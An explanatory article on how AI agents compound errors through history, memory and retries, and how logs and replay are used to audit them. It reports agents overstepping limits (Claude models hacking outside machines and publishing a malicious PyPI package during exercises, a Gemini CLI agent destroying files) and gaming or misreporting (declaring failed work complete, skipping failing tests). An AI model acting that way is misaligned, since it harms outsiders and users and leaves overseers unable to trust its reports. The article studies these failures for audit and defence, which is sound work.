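# How AI agents repeat and entrench errors, and how logs and replay are used to audit them

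## Agents, pipelines and the records they leave

An AI agent is a language model placed in a program that lets it take actions such as looking something up, editing a file, sending a message or paying a bill. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next one, sometimes for hours, with no person approving each step. An agent can repeat a mistake many times, pass it to other agents and base a good deal of later work on it before anyone notices. Auditing an agent means working out from stored records what it did, where it went wrong and what else the mistake affected.

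### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. The program around it, called the harness, does everything else. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness as the external system that determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored and when execution may stop. A tool is any function that the harness lets the model call by name, such as a shell command or a payment request. Some writers, including Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), call the harness "scaffolding".

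Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds an input from standing instructions, a list of tools and their arguments, a note on the agent's permissions, the current folder and the user's request. It sends this input to the model, which returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. If the user wants a diagram in a project's README file, the first reply may be a request to run the command that prints that file. The model can't run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the request and the output to the end of the input, and sends the whole input back to the model. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

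In this design the model keeps nothing between calls, so Codex resends the history each time, and each input normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. If the agent misreads a number at step three, the error is therefore still in the input at step forty. The loop ends when the model writes something like "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and no step checks whether that is true.

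Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can handle in one call. Bolin points out that an agent might use it up by making hundreds of tool calls. Codex then compacts the history, replacing it with a shorter version. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks the length of the accumulated text after each tool result and compacts the text if it exceeds a threshold.

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from first input to stop, and its trajectory is the sequence of actions and observations within it. A side effect is a change that an action makes outside the agent, such as a payment, a deleted file or a sent email. Unlike a wrong answer in a chat window, a wrong side effect has consequences even if no person acts on it.

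### From one run to a pipeline

In the simple case, a person starts a run, watches it and reads it to the end. In a pipeline, runs start on a schedule or when another agent hands over work, and they leave behind material that other runs use.

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, set up the AI Village to see what agents with a shared goal would do. Kozobarich (2026) followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day and has grown to 27 running for eight. The agents have memory files and their own virtual computers, and they communicate through a group chat, email and Google Docs. Each goal lasts one to three weeks, so on most days the agents start from what they left on earlier days.

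*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger and more tightly run team. One lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check step by step. Each agent worked on its own isolated machine and coordinated with the others through a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work, and a shared repository for the proof files. Teams of this kind can hardly work without such shared stores. In an earlier project on the same theorem, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the work.

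Agents that share a data store may serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) lists recent products where this happens, including a food-ordering tool that lets several people's agents add to one group cart, and Slack channels where agents from different companies work alongside a team's members.

Stored memory links earlier runs to later ones in much the same way. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* builds its standing instructions from several parts, including memory from earlier sessions. Saved notes therefore reach the model in the same block of text as the rules on safety and policy.

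### What outlasts a run

Very little of the agent's own working state survives by default. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as saying that in long projects "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Crashes can erase more. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the first design of a hosted agent service kept the harness, the working files and the session history together in one container, a sealed-off software environment. When a container failed, the session history was lost too. The engineers then moved the history out of the container into an append-only log, where new entries can be added but existing ones stay unchanged. If a harness crashes now, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event.

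Compaction also loses text, in the middle of a run that is otherwise going well. The harness has to drop messages before it is clear which ones a later step will need, and Anthropic notes that the dropped messages can't be recovered unless another part of the system stored them.

Side effects, however, persist whatever happens to the agent. So do memory notes, shared files, database rows and messages in a channel, which are kept so that later runs can use them. An agent that starts work the next morning finds the payment, the note and the edited file, but not the circumstances that produced them, unless a log recorded those too and someone gave the agent access to it.

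### A refund paid twice

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to refund €80 to a customer. The agent calls the payment service, which sends the money, but the reply is lost and the agent sees only a timeout. It assumes the payment failed and pays again. This time a confirmation arrives, and the agent reports the refund as done. It then saves the lesson "retry until confirmed" to a memory it shares with the shop's other agents. The agents that pay suppliers and return deposits read the note at the start of their next runs.

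The double payment is a realistic example. *RetryBench* (2026) explains that a call that times out may have failed before doing anything, may still be running, or may have finished without the agent seeing the result. Retrying fixes the problem in the first case but creates a duplicate in the other two. The same model can also respond inconsistently. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) describe a model that met the same fault twice and checked the current state before retrying only one of those times.

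How often this goes wrong depends heavily on the kind of failure. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran 25,930 episodes in which agents used simulated services such as billing, email and support tickets, while a fault injector made chosen calls fail. Li graded the episodes against a ledger of what the services had done. When the action had gone through and only the reply was missing, as with the refund agent, the six strongest models created duplicates in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked whether the action had gone through before trying again. Two weaker models created duplicates in 18%. All of the models were instructed to do everything exactly once, and the weaker ones did markedly worse without that instruction.

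Checking whether an action went through before repeating it helps only if the check can show the result. Among agents that checked after a lost reply, 13.4% of episodes ended in a duplicate when the service's listing lagged behind events, against 0.8% when it was up to date. When the first request was still in transit and arrived later, the strongest models duplicated it in 56% of episodes. Li proves that checking alone cannot prevent duplicates of delayed requests unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. Until it arrives, a delayed request looks the same as a lost one, so any agent that would eventually retry a lost request will also retry a delayed one. The shop's refund agent therefore probably either runs on a weaker model or checked a list of payments that was out of date.

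Payment companies let the caller attach a label, called an idempotency key, to a request. The service carries out a request with that key only once, however many times it arrives. Adyen promises in *API idempotency* that a caller who resends a payment after a timeout will cause only one charge. In Li's experiments, allowing a key on every action cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, since agents mostly used the keys when they had them. The shop in the example has no key on its refund call.

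Li also found that in 90% of the episodes that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. To the refund agent, the retry appears to have worked, so "retry until confirmed" is a reasonable rule for it to have learned.

The error can now be repeated, copied or entrenched. It is repeated when an agent makes it again. On Tuesday, for instance, the refund agent meets another timeout and pays another customer twice. Timing out, paying again and recording a success has become a flawed path, which is a sequence of actions that rests on a mistake and that an agent can carry out again. The error is copied when another run or another agent takes it up. The supplier agent, which had no part in the refund, reads the note and pays an invoice twice. The error is entrenched when later work depends on it, so that removing its first instance no longer removes its effects. For example,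 if the monthly accounts list both payments as refunds, a forecasting agent might conclude that more customers are returning the product, and the shop might then order less of it.

Correcting the refund agent stops it from repeating the error but doesn't change the supplier agent. Even after correcting both agents, deleting the note and getting the €80 back, the shop still has a bad forecast and too little stock.

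### A worker that does not tire

A human clerk could also pay a refund twice and draw the wrong lesson, but would go home at the end of the day and would work slowly enough for a colleague to see the second or third odd refund. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists the ability to work for longer among the ways agents differ from people, and notes that present institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough.

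The Fermat projects show how far off that assumption can be. In the first, according to Martin, one researcher and a few dozen agents produced 13 million lines of proof in 11 days, an average of more than 800 lines a minute. The later team of a thousand agents ran for 28.7 hours. If every agent was busy throughout, they worked about as many hours as one person does in fourteen years. All thousand ran the same model, so a weakness in one was likely a weakness in the rest. Nobody reads that fast, and the team left the reading to software. A classifier checked each command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the actions offline. A computer can also check every line of the proof, but most work has no comparable checker, including decisions such as whether to refund a customer.

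The set-up that lets an agent run so fast also allows its actions to be recorded in a detail that human work rarely leaves. Everything the model receives and every action it requests pass through the harness, which can store all of it. When a clerk makes a payment twice, the bank statement shows both payments and there may be an email, but anyone checking has to rely on the clerk's memory for what was on the screen and why the clerk pressed the button again.

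An event log is a time-ordered record of what the system did, written by the harness or by the systems it acts on. A transcript is the stored text of one run: the inputs, the tool calls and their results, and the model's written reasoning if it was saved. Replay means going through a recorded run again, either exactly as it happened or from a chosen point with one thing changed. In the refund case, the transcript would show a timeout, a second call and a confirmation, which looks like a recovery. The payment service's own log would show two payments, and an auditor needs both records to see the error.

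Such records may not exist in a given case. Nakajima (2026) complains in *The Log is the Agent* that developers of most agent software add logging last, once the rest works. Where developers do keep full records, outsiders seldom see them. Ezell and colleagues found that the public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning. Investigators often need that material to explain why the agent acted as it did.

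## How a single run repeats and builds on its own mistake

The refund agent went wrong on a single step, and a longer run has more chances to go wrong. For a rough estimate, suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting each step wrong, regardless of what happened before. Over 100 steps, its chance of making no errors is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and it makes one error on average (100 × 0.01).

Now suppose that the first error raises the rate to 5% for the rest of the run. The share of runs with no error is still 37%, since nothing changes until the first error occurs. The other 63% each have a first error, which adds 0.63 to the average number of errors per run. If that error comes at step *k*, 100 − *k* steps remain. Averaged over all runs, counting zero for those with no error, 36.6 steps remain after the first error, and at 5% each they add 1.83 errors. The total is about 2.5 errors per run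 instead of one. Among runs with at least one error, the average is 3.9 errors, against 1.6 at the constant rate. Both agents have the same number of failed runs on average, but the second leaves many more errors to clean up.

The figures of 1% and 5% are only illustrations, but there are good reasons to doubt that an agent's errors are independent. The harness resends the history without marking the mistakes in it, so each step may start from an earlier mistake. Training also teaches a model to produce text that fits what came before, and after a history full of mistakes, the text that fits best may be another mistake.

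### Errors in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested for this second problem on models that are now more than a year old. They first assume that each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and that the agent never corrects an error. The longest task it can finish with probability *s* then has about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. With 99% accuracy per step, the agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and with 99.9% accuracy, about 693. Small gains in accuracy would therefore let the agent finish much longer tasks, provided that accuracy stayed the same from the first step to the last.

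In one test, models received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This takes no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, more than half the runs of the best model in the test, Qwen3-32B, had at least one error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell. The graders counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline came from new mistakes and not just from an old one carried forward.

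The decline could have come from the length of the history or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate than at the start even when every earlier answer was right, so length alone does some harm. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), were nearly perfect after a correct history, but they too got worse as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

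*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the error rate after *d* steps as ε₀ + γ*d*/*L*, where ε₀ is the rate at the start, γ describes how fast the model's attention to earlier text decays, and *L* is the number of steps over which the model can still keep track of its own output. *L* is on the order of a hundred steps, although the context window holds around a hundred thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The formula assumes that all earlier steps were correct, but the paper also found that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely. A realistic version of the opening calculation would therefore need an error rate that rises gradually with length and also rises after errors.

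Most agents now run on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not self-condition, and their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible explanation is that rewarding them for getting tasks right during training weakened their tendency to continue whatever text came before. Another is that the history left out their earlier reasoning, and they worked on each new turn without referring back to their old answers.

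Later work suggests that reasoning is a weaker protection than this result implied. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, science and code, with failed attempts in their context. The models did worse, and their new solutions were noticeably closer to the failed ones. The effect was strongest in small models with downloadable weights, but frontier models showed it too. GPT-OSS-20B, which was badly affected, got worse over successive rounds when it worked from its own previous attempt. Even when told that the earlier attempt was wrong, the models generally still made errors with a similar structure.

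The two results are probably consistent. In the adding task, a reasoning model needs only the latest total and the new word, and can ignore the other 98 answers. A failed attempt at the same problem is much harder to ignore, because it is full of steps that look relevant. A coding agent on its third try at a bug has this problem, because its history contains two failed fixes and the reasoning behind them.

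A model that reliably solves a problem from a clean start may still fail once its context contains wrong answers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) had models attempt each problem 50 times, with and without earlier wrong answers in the context. For GPT-4.1 on a set of spatial puzzles, the correlation between success rates with no wrong answers and with two was only 0.13. A correlation of 1 would mean that the puzzles kept the same order of difficulty, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. So even a puzzle that the model nearly always solved from a clean start could become one that it often failed. The correlation for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.73, so its easier puzzles mostly remained the easier ones.

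One remedy is to keep the errors out of the model's input. When Sinha and colleagues let models see only the most recent turns, accuracy improved, and shorter windows improved it further. This suits a running total, where the model needs only its last answer. But an agent halfway through a refund may need an order number from forty steps ago, so it can't work from recent turns alone.

When asked to check their earlier work, Gemma3 models did better at first, but the extra checking filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

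Models seem to check their work better in a fresh context. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) used reasoning that models had written on hard mathematics problems with a lot of additional text in the input. It appended "Wait, let's check everything again" and let the models continue with or without the additional text. Accuracy improved in both cases, but more without the text. The additional text also made the models less likely to start a check on their own. Checking may therefore work poorly in a long run, which has the most to check, and a harness might do better to pass the work to a second call that contains only the task and the result.

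A middle course is to have the agent write down the current state at every step instead of reconstructing it from the history. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested models on a counter that went up by one each step, which they wrote out and read back every time. The counter stayed accurate where Sinha and colleagues' running total had failed, though adding one is also easier than looking up a two-digit number and adding that. But when the researchers inserted extra blocks of text into the context, the counter became far less accurate, while the model's handling of the current item declined much less. In the same situation, the refund agent would still read each new request correctly but lose track of how many refunds it had already paid.

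All of these tasks are simpler than most agent work, so Sinha and colleagues also examined failed runs from three agent benchmarks, which other researchers had already annotated. They judged that roughly 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) resembled self-conditioning. In one shopping run, the agent got stuck in an endless loop of rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These shares are rough estimates because deciding which step was wrong in such tasks is partly a matter of opinion.

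### Holding to a plan

An agent can also stick to a bad plan after seeing evidence against it. In 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30. By about action 70 it planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and wait for the exercise's target to install it. It carried out the plan more than 1,300 actions later, and 15 outside machines installed the package.

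Throughout the run, the model's written reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation. When Anthropic showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of the same model, the copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion at only 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently when the rest of the run was in its context.

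Anthropic suspected that the model carried on largely because it had already started. To test this, researchers restarted the recorded run near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one of its own turns followed the reminder, 45% when two did and 40% when three did. Without the reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth.

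Although the reminder had the same wording each time, it lost more than half of its effect after three turns. An ordinary agent may be hundreds of turns past its standing instructions when it does something risky. It would make sense for the harness to repeat the relevant rule immediately before a payment or deletion, rather than rely on its place at the top of the input.

Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might. By action 250, this share had dropped to about 15%. After the harness compacted the history at around action 870, the share was close to zero, including when the model published the package, until a second compaction at around action 1,690. It then jumped to 40% and settled at about 30%.

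Acknowledgements fell after the first compaction and partly recovered after the second. Perhaps the first summary kept the conclusion that everything was simulated and dropped the evidence against it, while the second weakened the conclusion as well. This is a guess, but it would explain why compaction does not reliably give the agent a fresh start.

Doubt alone did little to change the model's actions. Researchers edited the history at one point, just before the model committed to the plan, to make the real internet easier to recognise. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Adding a line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to upload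 the package.

The percentages should be read with caution. The model's answers depended on how the researchers presented the question, and it acknowledged possible harm twice as often (27% against 13%) when they described the question as a private note. The restarted runs also inherited the bad behaviour already in the transcript, and the added messages could not fully reproduce the original conditions. There was too much output for people to check, so other language models graded most of it. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, so the drop from 90% to 40% is more reliable than either figure. The runs were also hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, so a reminder about supplier invoices might wear off at a different rate.

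Newer models generally did better. In replays that started where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 itself held back about 23% of the time, Claude Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Claude Opus 5 every time. But Opus 5 almost always went ahead when given the history of a different incident. These tests covered only one turn each and gave the newer models a history that another model had written, so they are weak evidence of what either would do in a run of its own.

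Anthropic found that giving the model a way to quit also helped, especially early in a run. In one incident, an internal research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down automatically, and went looking for it on the internet. Researchers replayed the run with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When replayed from the point where it discovered the loss, the model gave up within four turns every time. When replayed from a later point, where it had been debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort after accidentally breaking its own target, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into an outsider's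 machine.

### A failed command that looked like a success

An agent may also show no doubt because it has misread the result of its own command. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost a folder of files while trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through typed commands. Gupta deleted his account of the incident, as ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* notes, but parts survive. Vanlightly, who read the transcript, retells the steps in *Remediation*, and a copy of the Hacker News discussion on frontpage quotes the request and some of the commands.

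Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move its files to "anuraag_xyz project". The agent correctly replied that it could not rename a folder from inside that folder. It proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files, and ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder. According to Vanlightly, the command failed but the agent assumed it had worked.

The agent then ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk stands for every file in the current folder, and the two dots stand for the folder one level up, where the new folder should have been. As a commenter on Hacker News pointed out, the asterisk does not cover subfolders, and the agent moved those separately. It then listed the original folder, saw no files there and declared this stage complete.

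Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to reverse the move. The agent tried to restore the files from the folder, which had never existed. It reviewed its earlier commands only after this failed, and concluded that the first had probably failed without an error message.

What happened to the files is less clear. The AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reports Gupta's explanation that, because the folder did not exist, Windows renamed each file to "anuraag_xyz project" in turn, and each one overwrote the last. But Gupta admitted that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the analysis with the help of AI. Several commenters disagreed with it. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name, and another that the overwriting should have left one file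 behind, but the listing showed none. Others suspected that the cause was the restrictions confining the agent to its project folder, since both commands reached outside it.

Under any of these explanations, the agent made the same reasoning mistake. It checked its work by looking in the wrong folder, the source, which would be empty after either a successful move or a deletion. According to the AI Incident Database's account, the agent lacked a read-after-write check, which means reading back what a command should have changed before relying on the change. If the agent had looked for the new folder after `mkdir`, it would have found that the folder was missing before any files were lost. The check has to read the current state, though, not an out-of-date listing like those in Li's experiments.

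The harness can cause this kind of misreading too. One commenter had used coding tools that didn't show the model whether a command had failed, or returned too little of the output to be useful. Most commands return an exit status, a number that is zero for success. If the harness always passes this number to the model and holds back any command that depends on a failed one, the model doesn't have to infer from empty output whether a command worked.

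Asking for a person's approval is of limited help here. Fortune (2026) reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can make it ask before certain actions, but that some let it decide more for itself to save time. Even a careful user in Gupta's position would have seen a `move` command that looked sensible, and would have had no reason to refuse it unless he knew the folder was missing.

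Agents sometimes notice and repair such damage. A commenter in the same discussion posted part of a transcript in which Claude deleted a whole source file while trying to remove one unused function. It noticed the mistake and restored the file using version control, which keeps earlier versions of a project. This worked because the user had told it to save a version after every command. Gemini CLI had no saved version, and it tried to repair the damage based on the same false assumption that had caused it. Vanlightly doubts that an agent in that state should be allowed to attempt a repair, since it might do more damage.

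Other developers in the discussion described mistakes that would be easier for an agent to build on. When their agents could not get code to work, some agents disabled it or marked the failing tests to be skipped. The test report then shows no failures, so anyone who relies on it, including the agent at its next step, has reason to think the code works.

### Retrying an action

An agent can easily check whether a folder is missing. But after a timeout like the refund agent's, there may not yet be any record of whether the refund went through, and the cost grows with each attempt. If the agent called the payment service five times, and every request succeeded but every reply was lost, the customer would receive €400.

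An idempotency key lets an agent retry a request without first checking whether the original went through. Suppose the request to refund order 1042 carries the key `refund-1042-1`, and the service stores the result under that key. If the reply gets lost and the agent calls again with the same key, the service returns the stored result as confirmation and doesn't issue a second refund.

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate refund only if the second request carries the same key as the first, which is easy to get wrong with an agent. An ordinary program retries by resending a stored request, including its key, but an agent usually writes a new tool call. If the model makes up a key for each call, or the harness attaches a random one whenever the tool runs, the first request might arrive as `c91e` and the second as `7f3a`. The service then treats them as separate refunds and pays both. The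 same thing can happen if the key was stored only in the agent's history and a compaction or crash between the two calls erases it.

A key created by the harness is therefore safer than one created by the model. The harness can build the key from details that identify the intended refund, such as the order, the item and whether this is the first refund for that item. It should save the key before it sends the first request and attach the same key to every later attempt. If the key used only the customer's name and the amount, a customer who returned two €80 jackets in separate orders would get only one refund. Including the time of the call would make every retry count as a new refund.

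Many actions, including most emails, have no such key, but the harness can still limit how often the agent repeats a call. If it allows two payment calls per order, the shop can lose at most one extra €80 on that order, however long the agent runs. The harness should count calls by order, not by their exact text, because rewording a payment's description makes a repeated call look new. At the limit, it also needs to give the agent an alternative, such as passing the refund to a member of staff. Otherwise the agent may look for another way to pay the customer, much as the early version of Opus 4.6 turned to other machines when it could not end its exercise.

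## How stored memory brings an error back

When a run ends, the mistakes in its history normally drop out of the agent's input. But if the agent has stored memory, the next run may start with them.

External memory is text that the harness keeps outside the model and can add to later inputs. The model itself doesn't change. On Monday, the shop's harness might store the refund request and everything the refund agent did about it. When a new refund request arrives on Tuesday, the harness searches for similar stored requests. It usually compares their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It adds the closest matches to the agent's input as examples, and the agent imitates them. If another payment times out, the agent pays again, as it did on Monday. The harness then stores Tuesday's run too, so on Wednesday the agent has two examples of paying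 twice.

A memory can hold these trajectories as they are, or it can hold a rule, a summary or a skill (a written procedure for one kind of task) that a model inferred from them. The rule "Retry until confirmed" is shorter than the trajectory and covers more tasks, but it omits that nobody knew whether the first payment had gone through. An agent could still notice this if it retrieved the trajectory, but not if it retrieved only the rule.

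### Imitating earlier runs

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied how closely agents follow the runs they retrieve. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned the path of a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on networked devices. Each started with 100 or 180 stored examples, worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, and retrieved one to four earlier runs per task. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 followed the same pattern on the driving task.

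As the memory filled up, the harness found closer matches for each new task, and the agent's output became more similar to the retrieved output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. The correlation alone doesn't prove much, since similar tasks often have similar answers. In a more convincing test, on the driving agent, they kept the same retrieved tasks but replaced the agent's stored outputs with correct ones. The agent immediately did better, so errors in the stored outputs must have caused some of its failures. When the harness stored every run, the gap between the agent's performance with correct outputs and with its own widened as it worked through more tasks.

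They also varied which runs the harness stored. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent got right.

| Runs added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run gave worse results than storing none, although the difference was negligible for the network-attack agent. Storing only correct runs gave the best results for all three agents, but an agent in ordinary use has no known answers to check its runs against. Storing only the runs that a model approved was much less reliable. It helped the hospital agent a great deal but made the driving agent perform worse than it did with no new runs stored.

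Deleting records also had mixed results. In one version, the harness deleted a record if the agent had retrieved it at least five times and had usually done badly on those tasks. Accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when the tasks were graded against the answer key, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a model graded them, probably because the model misjudged some useful records. Deleting records that the agent seldom retrieved was safer. When the answer key was used to filter new runs, deleting 70% of the hospital agent's records this way did not reduce its accuracy.

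Some of the records worth deleting were poor examples for the tasks that retrieved them, even though the tasks looked similar to the recorded ones. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) makes a related point that a successful run can later mislead an agent acting in physical or simulated surroundings if the run's actions or assumptions about those surroundings no longer hold. Suppose the shop switches to a payment service that refuses duplicate requests. A stored run in which an agent safely retried a request on the new service would be a bad example for any agent still using the old one.

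### From an old rule to a new one

In these experiments, the agent reuses an error that is already in memory. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this propagation and distinguish it from reproduction, in which the agent infers the same error again and stores it as a new rule. Reproduction follows a chain:

old rule → run → retrieved records → new rule

Suppose that on Tuesday the refund agent reads the rule "retry until confirmed", pays a customer twice and reports success. The harness stores the run. A week later, a model reviews recent refunds for lessons and writes, "If a payment times out, send it again." Its input included runs in which the agent followed the old rule and appeared to succeed, but not the rule itself.

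Deleting the old rule on Wednesday would not have prevented this. Later runs could no longer use the old rule, but Tuesday's run would still be in memory, and the new rule comes from that run. If the new rule already existed, it would stay in memory too, and a search for the old wording would not find it. Removing everything derived from a bad rule is a separate task, and it is harder than deleting the rule itself.

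Wang and colleagues break the probability of reproduction into three factors. The first, *q*, is the probability that, when a model writes a new rule, at least one of the records it retrieves came from a run with a bad rule in its input. The second, *α*, is the probability that the new rule is bad, given such a record. The third, *η*, is the probability that the harness then stores the bad rule. The probability of storing a bad rule by this route is *q* × *α* × *η*. With values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, for example, it would be 18% each time. Over ten independent occasions with the same values, the chance of storing at least one bad rule would be 1 − 0.82^10, or about 86%.

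These values are invented, and in practice they would change as the memory changed, but the formula is useful for comparing remedies. Deleting the old rule lowers *q* gradually, because fewer new runs use it. Excluding every run that had the rule in its input lowers *q* to zero immediately. A reliable check on new rules lowers *η*.

The evidence that harmful rules give rise to more harmful rules is only correlational. Wang and colleagues recorded which stored rules were in the agent's input during each run, so they could trace every new rule back to its parent rules. They flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the rule than on the others. In most of the six settings they examined, new rules with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged than other new rules, by as much as 55 percentage points.

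Difficult tasks could produce the same pattern without any inherited error. An agent retrieves rules about difficult tasks when it faces such tasks, which it often fails, so even a good rule can look harmful. Rules it later infers from those tasks will look harmful for the same reason. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They don't report how many rules were in each group.

The evidence is better for one part of the chain, in which a run leads to a written lesson that changes a later decision. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this on 11 current models with 256 invented office tasks. Each task offered two tools, one with a clearly better record. In a scripted earlier run, an agent chose the better tool, which failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next run. The fresh session could see the full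 record of both tools and knew about the failure.

With the lesson in memory, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time on average, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool with the lesson in memory, but Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time. Some of these choices were defensible, because a tool that has just failed might be broken. The effect was about 4 percentage points when the record included a statement that failures were independent of each other, and about 18 when it did not.

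Nakayashiki also tested the reverse case, in which the agent chose the worse tool and it happened to work. The resulting lessons had almost no effect. This finding may not apply to the refund agent, even though its rule also came from a bad decision that seemed to succeed. Nakayashiki's models could check each lesson against a reliable record of which tool was better, while the refund agent has only its own account of the refund, in which paying again worked.

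### When memory helps and when it hurts

Wang and colleagues measured the overall effect of memory with three open-weight models on the benchmarks ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, which consists of school science tasks in a text simulation. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on tasks it hadn't seen.

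Llama-4-Scout solved 29.3% of the ALFWorld test tasks without memory, but only 7.2% with ExpeL, a method that infers general lessons from successful and failed runs. ExpeL raised the other two models' scores, from 70.4% to 88.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Next and from 72.7% to 96.7% for Gemma-4-31B. Llama-4-Scout was the weakest of the three, and may have written worse lessons or applied good ones badly. The experiment can't show which, because each model both wrote the lessons and used them.

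The paper's title is harsher than its results. The success rates below are averages over all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| Design | Average success |
|---|---|
| No memory | 40.6% |
| Stored rules | 49.0% |
| Stored rules and trajectories | 49.3% |
| Stored trajectories | 53.5% |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

Stored rules beat no memory in all nine combinations, but they did worse than the stored trajectories they came from in seven. Adding the rules to the trajectories also lowered success in seven.

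Other researchers have had more success with inferred knowledge. In *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025), a memory of procedures corrected 17 of an agent's failures and introduced two new ones. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) describes a memory that stores each tip with the conditions under which it applies, and reports gains of up to 14.3 percentage points on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. The shop's rule would have been much safer with such a condition, for example "Retry until confirmed, if the service accepts an idempotency key."

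Stored rules can also go wrong when the runs behind them were correct. Many agents keep rewriting the lessons in memory as well as adding new ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it had already solved without memory. It could still solve every puzzle when it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, but it solved only slightly more than half after going through the set ten times and updating the lessons after each puzzle.

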